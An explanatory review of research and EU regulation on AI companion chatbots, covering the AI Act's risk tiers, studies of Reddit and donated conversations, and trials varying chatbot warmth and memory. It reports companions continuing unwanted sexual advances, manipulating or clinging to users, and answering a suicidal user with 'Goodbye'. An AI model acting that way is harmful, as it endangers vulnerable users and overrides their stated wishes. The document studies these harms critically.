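Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, are more cautious. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, guided by a panel that included nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations. It discusses companions as a possible risk to human autonomy, and describes the evidence on their psychological effects as early and mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find that chatbots relieve loneliness or have no measurable effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem.

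This does not contradict Common Sense Media's rating, because its testers studied how companions respond when a user pushes them, while Bengio and colleagues studied how using chatbots affects people.

Some of their most concrete figures are about ChatGPT users. OpenAI found that in a given week about 0.15% of them show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment, and about 0.07% show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues put the latter at roughly 490,000 people, which implies 700 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be just over a million. These are large numbers of people despite the very small percentages, but the figures don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises or that the attachment was harmful. The rates could also be quite different on an app built for companionship.

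Evidence is scarce partly because companies give outside researchers little access to conversation records. Few studies have followed users for long. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait. An earlier update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), described the risks as "underexplored" and likely to vary with the user, the use and the software's design. If so, a single risk label for all companions will overstate or understate the risk in some cases.

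### Why the EU AI Act does not list companions

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, transparency, and minimal or none. It prohibits practices at the top level and places requirements on high-risk systems, such as having a process for managing risks. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because of its purpose, if that purpose appears in a list called Annex III. The list covers eight areas:

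- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential services, such as welfare benefits and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Companionship is not on the list. Many of the listed uses involve an institution deciding something about a person, such as whether to hire them or pay them a benefit. A companion makes no such decision. The user chooses to talk to it, and any harm may build up over many conversations that each seem harmless on their own.

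Under Article 7 of the Act, the European Commission can add a use to Annex III without new legislation if the system is intended for one of the annex's eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To compare risks, the Commission considers factors including the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the data it handles and the extent of current and potential harm.

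A chatbot intended for friendship does not seem to belong in any of the eight areas. If it does not, it does not meet Article 7's conditions, however its harms compare with those of other systems. Creating a ninth area would take new legislation, and the Commission does not have to review the list of areas until August 2028.

Some companions might count as high-risk because they recognise emotions, a use that Annex III lists under biometrics. Knox and colleagues considered this reading but thought the Act mainly addressed categorising people by their faces or other biometric data. A companion that judged a user's mood from their voice would fit this category better than one that relied on typed messages.

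Article 5 of the Act could apply to a companion whether or not it is high-risk. It prohibits systems that cause significant harm through manipulation or deception, or by exploiting a person's age, disability or social and economic situation. A companion that exploited a lonely child to keep them paying might be an example. But the ban on manipulation is aimed at purposeful techniques, so it may be hard to apply to a chatbot that became flattering or clingy through training without anyone at the company intending it. A regulator would also have to link the harm to the chatbot.

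### The Commission's review of May 2026

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234, 20 May 2026) was the first annual review of the prohibited practices and high-risk uses. The Commission asked member states for their views, received 547 responses to a public consultation and examined 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025.

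Many member states saw no need to change Annex III, largely because the rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply. One member state asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should be high-risk, and consultation respondents repeatedly raised both these chatbots and companions. About a fifth of respondents wanted Annex III expanded, but that figure covers requests on all subjects, not just chatbots.

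The European Commission answered that existing law may already deal with some of the risks of companions. It cited Article 5, the rules on emotion recognition, the duty to tell users they are talking to an AI, and EU law on online platforms and data protection. It decided to monitor companions closely in the coming years and collect more evidence on whether these protections are adequate. It left Annex III unchanged, explaining that an addition requires "a demonstrable and comparable risk", not just novelty or public concern.

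The Commission did not conclude that companions are low-risk, and the review does not compare them in detail with the uses already in Annex III. Its evidence was also fairly old when it was published, as the consultation had closed in July 2025. The duty to tell users they are talking to an AI seems a particularly weak protection against dependence, because people who know this still become attached.

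By contrast, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, after the Commission identified a possible gap in Article 5 concerning them. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Lawmakers can therefore change the Act quickly when they agree that it has a gap.

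High-risk status would not bring immediate protection. When the Commission published its review, the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

### Should the EU reclassify companions?

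The main argument for reclassification is that it would make companies look for risks before anyone is hurt, whereas Article 5 covers only the most harmful practices. It would also narrow the regulatory gap between apps that are marketed differently but used in similar ways. An app marketed as a treatment for depression is likely to count as a medical device and face strict controls, but a companion app marketed only as a friend can avoid those controls while having much the same conversation with a depressed user. Several of the Article 7 criteria also support reclassification, since some companions have tens of millions of users and they handle very intimate data.

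Opponents can reply that a companion is hard to compare with a system that helps decide who gets housing benefit. Member states also reasonably argued that the EU should see how the high-risk rules work before extending them. Opponents can add that the evidence of harm is mixed, but this objection is weakened by companies' control of much of the data that could settle the question. A study for the Commission, summarised in MLex's *Under-13s shouldn't be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026), recommended requiring providers of digital services, including companions, to show that their products are safe for minors.

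It is harder to decide which products to include. High-risk status under Annex III depends on a system's intended purpose, yet far more people seek company from general-purpose assistants than from companion apps. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, under the Commission's draft guidance, providers of multi-purpose systems should either exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts or meet the high-risk duties. If companionship became a high-risk use, the maker of an assistant might declare that its product was not for companionship, while people continued to confide in it.

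The Commission has since taken a different approach for children. Its proposed KIDS Act of September 2026 targets design features likely to make minors emotionally dependent (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The same duties would apply to companions and general-purpose chatbots that minors can use, so the distinction between them would matter much less. The proposal leaves open whether attached adults need similar protection.

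## What do records of real conversations show?

Companies share few records of companion conversations, so researchers have relied on screenshots that users post on Reddit or whole chat histories that users donate for study. Screenshots are plentiful, but people post the exchanges that amused, surprised or upset them. Donated histories contain much more ordinary conversation but come from far fewer people.

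### Do companions mirror their users' emotions?

Researchers collected more than 17,000 chats that users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps had posted as screenshots on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. An AI model extracted the text with about 90% accuracy. A second model scored each side's messages for eight emotions: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise, joy, love and optimism.

The researchers then treated each chat as two series of scores, one for the user and one for the chatbot, and measured how closely the two moved together. Real pairs moved together more closely than random pairs, in which the user came from one chat and the chatbot from another. Single replies also followed the user's scores. When a user's joy score rose, the score of the chatbot's next reply rose by about a third as much. For sadness the figure was about a sixth, and for anger about a ninth.

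This is good evidence of mirroring, but the researchers also say that chatbots amplify emotions, which these figures do not support. A reply that moves a third as far as the user's message responds to the emotion without amplifying it. The researchers also found that replies to strongly emotional messages scored above the chatbot's own average, but amplification would mean scoring above the user. The claim holds up better for positive emotions, because chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than users over whole chats, and less anger and disgust. A companion seems to follow its user's mood while staying more cheerful.

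Some of the matching must also come from the subject of the conversation. If someone writes that their dog has died, almost any sensible reply will sound sad. Random pairs do not share a subject, so comparing them with real pairs cannot remove this effect. Researchers would need the same scores for messages between friends to know whether companions mirror people unusually closely.

### Is emotional entanglement inevitable?

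The researchers call emotional entanglement "an inevitable byproduct" of preference-aligned models. They argue that preference training rewards agreeable and empathetic replies, which set off the same processes that bond people to each other. PRISM-X supports the first part of the argument, since training on ordinary ratings made its models more relationship-seeking.

However, the Reddit chats cannot show that preference training caused the mirroring, because the study had no comparison model. A proper test would have similar people talk to versions of the same model from before and after preference training. The mirroring has other plausible explanations. A model trained only to predict text already tends to match the tone of a conversation, because people usually do so in the text it learned from. Companion apps also instruct their chatbots to play loving partners, and users choose those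 characters.

"Entanglement" is also a claim about what users feel, but the study measured only what they and the chatbots wrote. "Inevitable" is too strong a word. Kirk and colleagues made a model more distant or friendlier by adjusting its internal workings, so a developer who wanted a less intimate companion could build one. Preference training probably pushes chatbots towards replies that encourage a bond, but companies can limit this effect.

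### When users raised sex, violence or self-harm

The same researchers ran the chats through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for sexual content, violence, harassment and self-harm. In about 27% of chats, at least one message scored above 0.5 out of 1. This figure includes a lot of fiction and erotic role-play, and it doesn't measure how many users were harmed. In one of the study's examples of violence, a user tells the chatbot that they have murdered its entire family, and the chatbot calls the user a monster.

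GPT-4.1 then sorted the chatbots' replies to high-scoring messages into five types. Chatbots played along with roughly 60–70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones. They refused or deflected fewer than 10%. Self-harm messages were the exception. About 12% of replies to them were polite refusals, and about 27% were incoherent or non-answers. One user wrote that they would try to end their life that night, and the chatbot answered "Goodbye".

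These percentages are rough, because people who checked 100 of GPT-4.1's labels found only 61% of them correct. "Playing along" also covers very different situations. An adult who starts an erotic scene on an app that offers them is getting what they asked for, but the same willingness to go along with the user is dangerous when the user is suicidal.

The researchers conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but this is less clear from their counts. They recorded the turn in which each side first crossed the 0.5 threshold. In the opening turn, 674 users and 383 chatbots crossed it for sexual content, but the numbers for violence were almost even, at 662 and 623. From the second turn on, chatbots had the higher counts for sex, violence and harassment. Many of these chatbots may have been responding to a user who had already crossed the threshold. But screenshots often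 leave out the start of a conversation, so they may not show who started the harmful exchange.

### How Replika behaved badly

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) focused on what the chatbot did wrong. They collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 people had posted to the largest Reddit forum for Replika between March 2017 and March 2023, along with what each person wrote about the exchange.

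Two researchers first coded a random sample of the excerpts using existing lists of AI harms. Those lists dealt mostly with outcomes such as financial loss and had no category for a chatbot that manipulates or cheats on its user, so the researchers borrowed categories from the study of human relationships. They arrived at 13 harmful behaviours in six groups and used GPT-4o to code the remaining excerpts for these behaviours.

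| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances, simulated attacks, approval of crimes |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Dismissing the user's feelings, control, manipulation, infidelity |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | False statements about the world or about the chatbot itself |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults and prejudiced remarks |
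| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging or making light of either |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Suggesting that it has watched the user or obtained private information |

The percentages are shares of the excerpts that contained harmful behaviour, which made up 29.3% of the collection. That share may be too high. Human coders found harm in 454 of the 2,000 excerpts they coded by hand, or 22.7%. The gap is too large to be chance, so GPT-4o probably applied the categories more loosely than the human coders did. At the human coders' rate, the collection would contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts instead of 10,371.

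Sexual misconduct appeared in about 5% of all the excerpts, and encouragement or trivialising of self-harm and suicide in just under 1%. Even these are rates among forum posts, where an alarming reply is much more likely to appear than a dull one. Researchers have also tested Replika with simulated crises, which is a better way to measure how often it fails a suicidal user.

Zhang and colleagues counted behaviour as harmful if the user said it had upset them or if it could plausibly lead to harm, so their examples are very mixed. In one, Replika tells a user that the French Open is a golf tournament. In another, classed as a "privacy violation", it says it once hid a camera in someone's house. Most of the physical aggression took place in role-play. In a popular challenge, forum members gave Replika an imaginary weapon to see what it would do.

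Users described Replika continuing to make unwanted sexual advances after they had told it to stop, or even though they thought of it only as a friend. Some of those who complained were under 18. These advances are harder to excuse as role-play, because in any role-play the chatbot should stop when the user withdraws.

Relational transgressions are the category most specific to companions. One user told Replika that their daughter had been bullied, and it replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. From a search engine this would be a useless answer, but the user had expected sympathy and was furious. Replika probably lost track of the conversation, which current models do much less often. Other examples look more like the clinging that Knox and colleagues worry about. When a user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with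 it.

### Four roles for the chatbot

Zhang and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role in these exchanges by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. Replika is a "perpetrator" when it starts the behaviour and carries it out, for example by insulting someone without provocation. It is an "instigator" when it raises the idea but leaves the act to the user, for example by saying how cool smoking is. When the user starts the behaviour, Replika is a "facilitator" if it joins in or offers help, such as with a plan to drink heavily, and an "enabler" if it encourages the user or fails to object. In one case it responded enthusiastically to a user who spoke of jumping from a building.

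Distinguishing these roles is useful because they call for different fixes. A company can reduce unprovoked insults by cleaning up the training data and filtering replies. To stop enabling, it needs a chatbot that can recognise a dangerous message and disagree with the person who sent it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the company is most responsible when the chatbot is a perpetrator, but an enabler can do far more damage than a perpetrator if the user is suicidal. They do not report how often Replika played each role, so their study does not show who usually starts harmful exchanges either.

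### Signs of overreliance in donated chats

Nguyen and colleagues avoided the worst of the screenshot problem by using donated chat histories from Replika and Character.AI. Earlier researchers had surveyed 303 adult users, of whom 167 agreed to donate their chats and 130 supplied more than fragments. After excluding pure storytelling, the team had 114 conversations from 110 people. Three to five annotators labelled the user's messages in each conversation, and the team kept the labels that a majority agreed on.

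The labels came from a review of 44 earlier papers, which the team condensed into 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance. These include the five most common and the three that describe replacing other people or being unable to stop:

| Behaviour | What counted | Conversations, out of 114 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | Showing affection or concern for it, or crediting it with feelings | 58 |
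| Sharing private life | Telling it about personal matters such as family, health or money | 35 |
| Trusting its personal advice | Seeking, accepting or acting on its guidance | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | Relying on it for comfort, relief or closeness | 16 |
| Emotional deference | Letting it judge one's feelings or important personal decisions | 13 |
| Exclusivity | Calling it more understanding than people, or irreplaceable | 5 |
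| Less need for others | Saying that it reduces the wish for human company | 5 |
| Compulsive return | Going back despite trying to stop or knowing that it does harm | 1 |

The remaining six were rarer than emotional deference. They include distress when the AI steps out of its role, hurt after an argument with it and fear of losing it.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. The share of conversations is much larger because one message is enough for a conversation to count. Half of the 72 conversations had four or fewer such messages. Five conversations contained 60.7% of all such messages, so the results mostly reflect a few intense relationships.

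The 63.2% is not the share of users who rely on a companion too much. Overreliance is by definition compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy, and the two most common behaviours are not in themselves any of these. For example, someone who tells a chatbot that their parents have been fighting has only shared something private. The behaviours closest to the definition are much less common. Emotional deference appeared in 11% of conversations, exclusivity in 4% and compulsive return in fewer than 1%.

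Those lower figures probably miss some cases. A person who cannot stop using a companion chatbot has no particular reason to tell it. The habit would only become visible over weeks, but half of the 63 people whose records had usable dates had histories spanning no more than about two and a half hours.

### Why separate overreliance from harm?

Nguyen and colleagues use "overreliance" for how a person depends on the AI and "relational harm" for what happens to the person as a result. If researchers counted every sign of dependence as a harm, they could not test whether dependence leads to harm, because it would do so by definition.

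The team therefore labelled harm separately, using 35 categories ranging from sadness to the breakdown of a marriage. A bad experience counted only if it was clearly linked to the AI. One man told Replika that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and it responded by asking his name. His distress at this reply counted as relational harm, but his grief over the affair would not.

By this standard, 12 of the 114 conversations (10.5%) showed harm. Even if all 12 were among the 72 with signs of overreliance, the other 60 showed no harm that an annotator could see. This is the study's best evidence for treating overreliance and harm separately.

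The harms varied widely in seriousness. One of the 12 conversations was a brief chat in which a joke fell flat and the user turned down the chatbot's offer of friendship. In a much more serious one, a woman asked her companion for advice about her boyfriend and told it she would hold it responsible if they broke up. She also said she was sad to be talking to an AI because she felt she had nobody else.

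Benefit and harm could occur in the same relationship, so a single label of "helpful" or "harmful" would leave out something important. One user told her AI partner that it had helped keep her alive, and the AI encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. But she also felt guilty for not giving it enough time and feared that it no longer cared whether she came back.

The two lists still overlap, because "dependency" and "attachment" are listed as harms while emotional dependence is listed as an overreliance behaviour. The researchers report that emotional dependence most often occurred alongside dependency, but part of that link comes from the overlap between the labels. Listing attachment as a harm also seems inconsistent with their view that attachment to an AI need not be harmful. A stricter list of harms would include only consequences, such as lost sleep or a neglected friendship,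 though these are much harder to find in a chat.

Their close reading of how overreliance and harm occur together also covered only the 12 conversations in which they had found harm. To learn which behaviours are warning signs, they would need to compare these with the conversations that showed the same behaviours but no harm. This matters to companies that hope to use automatic detection as a safeguard, because a behaviour that is easy to detect can be a poor indicator of who is in trouble.

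### From frequency to cause

None of these records shows how common a behaviour is among all companion users. The Reddit studies describe what people chose to post, and the donated chats describe English-speaking adults who were willing to let researchers read their conversations. It is hard to know which way donation skews the results, because people with the most intense relationships might be either more or less willing to donate. The donated chats are still the better guide to everyday use, because they include the dull parts of conversations too.

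Transcripts show the order of events within a chat better than they show causes or later effects. In one donated conversation, a chatbot encouraged a young woman to see a therapist, and she answered that she could not afford one and was starting to hate herself. Her despair followed the suggestion, and the annotators counted it as a harm. But she had already been struggling with her family and her relationship, and might have said the same to a friend who suggested therapy. Another user told their companion chatbot that talking to it had revealed how lonely they were. That might be the start of a problem or a useful discovery, depending on what the user did next, which the transcript does not show.

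Interviews can fill part of this gap. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day, had 22 adults talk to it for a month, and then went through the chats with them. Day had a hidden strategy for each conversation. Sometimes it kept asking about the person's feelings. This would look like kindness in a transcript, but some participants said it made them feel pushed. When Yun and colleagues revealed the strategies, some participants felt more in control, while others stopped feeling that Day had a mind of its own.

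Even a complete chat history and an interview cannot show how someone would have fared with a different companion, or without one. If people who are already isolated are more likely to use companions, the same link between reliance and harm could appear even if the chatbot had no effect. To test whether the chatbot contributes to the harm, researchers need an experiment that assigns similar people to different chatbots, or to none, and tracks what happens to them outside the chat.

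## Is it personalisation or human-like talk that creates attachment?

The best evidence so far suggests that human-like talk creates attachment more than personalisation does. In a four-week British trial, people became more attached to a chatbot that acted like a friend than to a cold and formal one, while giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made little difference. In a shorter trial at Google DeepMind, personalisation did not make people feel closer to a chatbot. However, the only personalisation in both trials was giving the chatbot text about the user. Training a companion on a user's own choices could adapt it more deeply, but researchers have hardly tested how attached people become to such a companion.

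### How the two could reinforce each other

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, argue that a chatbot feels like a partner in a relationship when it responds to what the user has just said, seems to share a past with them, and seems to be someone, with a stable personality and apparent feelings. Characters in novels have rich personalities but cannot answer a reader. ELIZA could answer, but it had no lasting history with anyone. Current companion chatbots can combine all three properties.

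Personalisation does most to create a sense of shared history, and human-like dialogue does most to make the chatbot seem to have a self, but each can make the other more convincing. A chatbot that remembers a user's exam may seem to care about it, and the question "How did it go?" means more to the user if the chatbot seems to have been wondering.

The theory draws on 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI classifier judged likely to be by teenagers. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot was not real. Others kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten, or copied old conversations into a new account to keep the same companion.

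These posts make the theory plausible but do not test it. The search favoured posts that mentioned attachment together with distress or social problems. Also, users who mourn a companion's lost memories are already attached to the companion, so memory might help maintain the bond without having created it.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reaches a similar view using attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their carers. An attached person tries to stay close to someone, is distressed at losing them, turns to them for comfort and gains the confidence to explore the world. De Freitas finds signs of all four among users of AI companions, though the evidence is weakest for the last.

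De Freitas also compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and other people on seven features that could strengthen a bond. Only AI companions have all seven, at least in part. A celebrity seems to have an inner life but does not answer. A pet responds but cannot follow what its owner is going through. A friend can respond and understand but is sometimes busy or critical. In this account, personalisation helps a companion seem empathetic, and human-like behaviour makes it seem to have a mind.

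Listing a chatbot's features does not show how much each one contributes to attachment. In a survey that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except close family, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. Replika is more human-like, but people also choose it because they want a relationship, so the survey cannot separate the effect of its design from the effect of who chooses it.

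In an experiment, "reinforcing each other" has a precise meaning. Personalisation and human-like talk interact if adding personalisation to a human-like chatbot raises attachment by more than adding it to a plain one:

interaction = (both − human-like only) − (personalised only − neither)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attachment averages 40 out of 100 for a plain chatbot, 42 for a personalised one and 46 for a human-like one. If a chatbot with both properties scores 48, the two effects add up. If it scores 55, the interaction between them adds another 7 points, and testing each property separately would badly underestimate the effect of combining them.

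### A trial that varied warmth, memory and topic

Kirk and colleagues ran their trial between April and June 2025 with 2,028 British adults, 1,820 of whom finished. Every weekday for four weeks, participants talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes. The researchers randomly varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether people discussed their emotional and personal lives or debated UK policy.

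They controlled relationship-seeking with a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal calculations. As a language model reads a conversation, it represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. At one layer of the model, the researchers replaced each activation h with

h + λv

where v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. To find v, they used almost 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Training adjusted v until adding it favoured the relationship-seeking reply and subtracting it favoured the other.

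The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the chatbot was ordinary Llama, at 1 it was very warm and sociable, and at −1 it was cold and formal. In a calibration study, 297 people rated the chatbot as steadily warmer and more human-like as the dose rose, and about equally coherent at every dose.

Most of the published results compare the two positive doses with the two negative ones, so they show how a friendly chatbot differs from a cold one. The difference between a friendly chatbot and an ordinary one is probably smaller.

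### Did people become more attached?

People with friendly chatbots scored higher on all four of the trial's weekly measures of attachment, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Separation distress, measured by agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", was 6.0 points higher. Perceived understanding, which covers feeling connected and understood, was 10.3 points higher. Reliance on the AI was 2.7 points higher, and comfort with sharing personal thoughts was 2.5 points higher. People were fairly comfortable sharing personal thoughts whichever chatbot they had, with an average score of 68.

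Meanwhile, people found the friendly chatbots less engaging over time. After the first conversation, they rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings for the friendly chatbots had fallen about as fast as ratings for the cold ones had risen. People found the two equally helpful throughout. The decline in engagement is a problem for preference training, because raters who judge a single conversation will overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly model a month later.

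Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from addiction research between liking and wanting, in which someone can want a thing more while enjoying it less. In the trial, separation distress grew by 1.9 points a week on average, and the gap between friendly and cold chatbots widened by roughly 0.9 points a week. Perceived understanding fell over the same period, and the drop was faster with the friendly chatbots.

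The growth in distress is weaker evidence than it looks because most of it came in the final week, when "finished this week" meant finished for good. People may have been reacting to a real ending, after three weeks in which their attachment had barely changed. Some may also have been sorry to lose a paid task, but that would not explain why people were sadder to lose a friendly chatbot.

The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them leave immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. Of those who reached this point, 44% said goodbye. They reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once.

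However, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to friendly chatbots than to cold ones. The goodbye rate was highest for moderately friendly chatbots, but it was also raised for the coldest ones. The behavioural test is therefore better evidence that a month of contact creates some attachment than that friendliness does.

People in the trial who had used a friendly chatbot also scored 5.8 points higher on their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In the single-conversation study, the chatbot's style made no clear difference to that likelihood a month later. Repeated contact with a friendly chatbot may therefore create some of the demand for companions that companies say they are meeting.

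### The effect of the topic

What people talked about also mattered. Discussing emotional and personal matters, rather than debating policy, raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of a friendly chatbot. It also made people 6.7 points more comfortable with sharing personal thoughts, and this gap more than doubled over the month.

Part of the difference in reliance comes from how the researchers measured it. They asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. Both are more likely after a conversation about a failing relationship than after one about tax. Even so, the result suggests that people could come to rely a good deal on a fairly impersonal assistant if they bring it their personal problems.

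### Why moderate friendliness had the largest effect

Attachment did not keep rising with the dose. It peaked at about 0.5, as did engagement, interest in future companionship and the tendency to see the AI as a friend. Kirk and colleagues described the pattern with a curve of this form:

outcome = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

For attachment, the coefficient on λ (b) was positive, while those on λ² (c) and λ³ (d) were negative. At small positive doses, λ² and λ³ are much smaller than λ, so the bλ term dominates and attachment rises. As λ approaches 1, the negative terms become large enough to lower attachment again. The exact dose at which attachment peaks is uncertain because the trial included only two positive doses.

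The researchers compare the drop at the highest dose to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that shows a lot of emotion or claims a rich personal history may put people off in the same way. In most addictions, by contrast, a larger dose usually means more dependence.

Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to make a chatbot moderately friendly, but little reason to make it as emotional as possible. Attachment was also strongest at moderate levels of friendliness. The median model released in 2025 had a level of relationship-seeking equivalent to a dose of 0.28, and the trend was upwards. General-purpose assistants were approaching the dose that produced the most attachment, without anyone having to design them as companions.

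### What memory added

Participants noticed when the chatbot had a memory, but the memory changed little else. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, those whose chatbot had a memory gave an average score of 83.6, compared with 33.0 for the rest.

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Friendly rather than cold chatbot | Personal rather than political topics | Memory rather than none |
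| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging | +7.4 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 | No clear effect |
| Helpful | No clear effect | −4.3 | No clear effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| Seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |

Kirk and colleagues found that memory improved some measures of the relationship but had no detectable effect on most. The comparison with friendliness isn't entirely fair, because they varied friendliness from very cold to very warm but only switched memory on or off. Memory covering several years might have a larger effect than memory covering four weeks.

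Memory may also have added little because friendly chatbots apparently made people feel known without it. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a friendly version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one.

This finding weakens the survey evidence in Freire and colleagues' review, which linked attachment to seeing a companion as personalised or human-like. If human-like talk makes a chatbot seem personalised, perceived personalisation will correlate with attachment in surveys even when the chatbot has no information about the user. Separating the effects of personalisation and human-like talk requires an experiment that controls what information the chatbot has about the user.

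The trial was well suited to measuring an interaction because it varied memory and friendliness independently, and the statistical analysis included a term for it. But the main paper reports only the average effect of memory across all doses, not an estimate for this term, and the average could hide an interaction. Suppose memory made people 3 points more attached to a friendly chatbot and 3 points less attached to a cold one, perhaps because a cold chatbot that recalls personal details feels like surveillance. The average effect would be zero, even though memory strengthened attachment to the kind of chatbot that companion apps offer.

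### Did anyone's wellbeing change?

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

Friendly and cold chatbots had the same effect on emotional health, to within about 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary). Their effects on social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Memory had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

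Because the margins of error are narrow, these null results make it unlikely that a few minutes a day with a friendly chatbot substantially helps or harms the average adult's mental health within a month. They do not rule out serious effects on a small number of people, or on someone who talks to a companion for hours every night.

People felt slightly better right after talking to a friendly chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100. This benefit shrank over the month and did not appear in the final questionnaires.

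Those who discussed emotional and personal matters ended the month with worse emotional health than those who debated policy, but the difference was very small (0.06 standard deviations). The emotional conversations did not necessarily do harm, because the emotional group was about the same as people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the policy group had improved relative to them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that talking to an AI about one's problems may take time from something more beneficial. However, they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

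### What does a "number needed to harm" of 23 mean?

Averages can hide people who react badly, so the researchers estimated how each participant's liking for the AI and their separation distress changed over the month.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They treat rising distress combined with falling liking as a sign that dependency is forming. To express the added risk, they used a measure from epidemiology:

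number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who used a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would be expected to show this pattern, or about 43 extra cases per 1,000 people. The figure was the same for discussing emotional rather than political topics. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly chatbot, there would be one extra case for every 11 people, or about 91 per 1,000, compared with those who debated policy with a cold one. The reported odds imply that the pattern appeared in roughly 27% of the first group and 18% of the second.

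These figures are much weaker evidence of addiction than they sound. The classification uses only the direction of each change, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts as showing signs of dependency. The pattern was also common among people debating policy with a cold chatbot, and few people worry about those users.

The "dependency" pattern is also harder to interpret because friendly chatbots started with much higher ratings, which had more room to drop. At the end of the month, people still found them more engaging than the cold ones, so a user can fit the pattern while enjoying the chatbot more than someone who does not fit it. The results are best read as an early warning that friendliness and personal topics together shift people towards wanting a chatbot more than they enjoy it. To show harm, researchers would have to find that these users later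 lost sleep, money or friends.

### Five days of personalised advice

Akbulut and colleagues' trial at Google DeepMind focused mainly on personalisation. For five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting advice from a chatbot about their relationships with other people, such as how to set boundaries or plan a difficult conversation. In the memory group, the chatbot had summaries of its earlier conversations with each participant. In the profile group, it had a description of each participant based on a long questionnaire, and in the control group it had no information about them.

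Each day, participants chose one of seven pictures of two circles, representing themselves and the AI, to show how close they felt to it. Closeness rose by about 0.15 steps per session in all three groups. Over the whole study, it averaged 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the profile group. These differences are well within the margin of error, even though participants recognised the personalised chatbots as more personalised.

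Akbulut and colleagues conclude that exposure matters more than personalisation. The comparison between groups supports what they say about personalisation well, but the role of exposure is less certain because everyone had the same five sessions. The daily topics also moved from general values to past hurts and difficult conversations. That shift might have made people feel closer to the chatbot even if repetition did not.

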